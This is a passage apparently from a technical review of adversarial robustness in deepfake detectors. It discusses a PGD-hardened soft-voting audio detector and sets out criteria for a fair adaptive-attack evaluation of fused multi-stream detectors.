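For audio detectors, too, a very low attack success rate is hard to interpret without details of the attack. In *Secure Deepfake Audio Detection with a Soft-Voting Ensemble of PGD-Hardened Heterogeneous Models*, Aishy, Wahid and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained two ResNets and another convolutional network with PGD attacks and combined them by soft voting. Soft voting is another name for the average-score rule, so this design fuses finished scores. The ensemble was 89.0% accurate, 3.83% better than the best single model, and PGD attacks succeeded only 0.16% of the time.

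The abstract doesn't specify whether the attacker followed the gradient of the averaged vote or attacked the models separately, and it gives no perturbation budget. Soft voting doesn't block gradients or add randomness, so it would be straightforward to test the ensemble against an attacker with full access to the vote. The low success rate may come mainly from adversarial training. The paper's keywords include mel-spectrograms, which show how the strength of different pitches changes over time. If all three models use them, the ensemble combines different network designs but only one feature domain.

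### What a fair test requires

A convincing test of a fused detector uses an adaptive attack against its final decision, with exact or approximate gradients through every stream and through the layers or rule that combine them. The tester should increase the allowed perturbation until nearly every attack succeeds. If the success rate stops rising before then, the tester should suspect gradient masking and try more steps, other starting points and gradient-free attacks.

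If the detector has a random step, the tester should check the finished file on random versions of the detector that the attack did not average over. Repeated attempts also make evasion more likely. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, someone who can submit a fake 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through.

One way to measure redundancy without computing an attack is to replace one stream's features for a fake image with those of a genuine photograph, leaving the other streams unchanged. If most verdicts change from fake to genuine, that stream is a single point of failure. Repeating this for every stream would show whether joint training has produced the unequal weights described above, but a detector that passes could still be fooled by one change that misleads all its streams.

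To credit the result to the mix of domains, the tester also has to attack a single-domain network of similar size, trained on the same data and with the same adversarial training. The tester needs to set both systems' thresholds in advance on ordinary genuine images, at the same false-alarm rate. The results should count fakes that pass as genuine separately from genuine files that the attack makes look fake. The tester should also save each altered file in an ordinary format before checking it.
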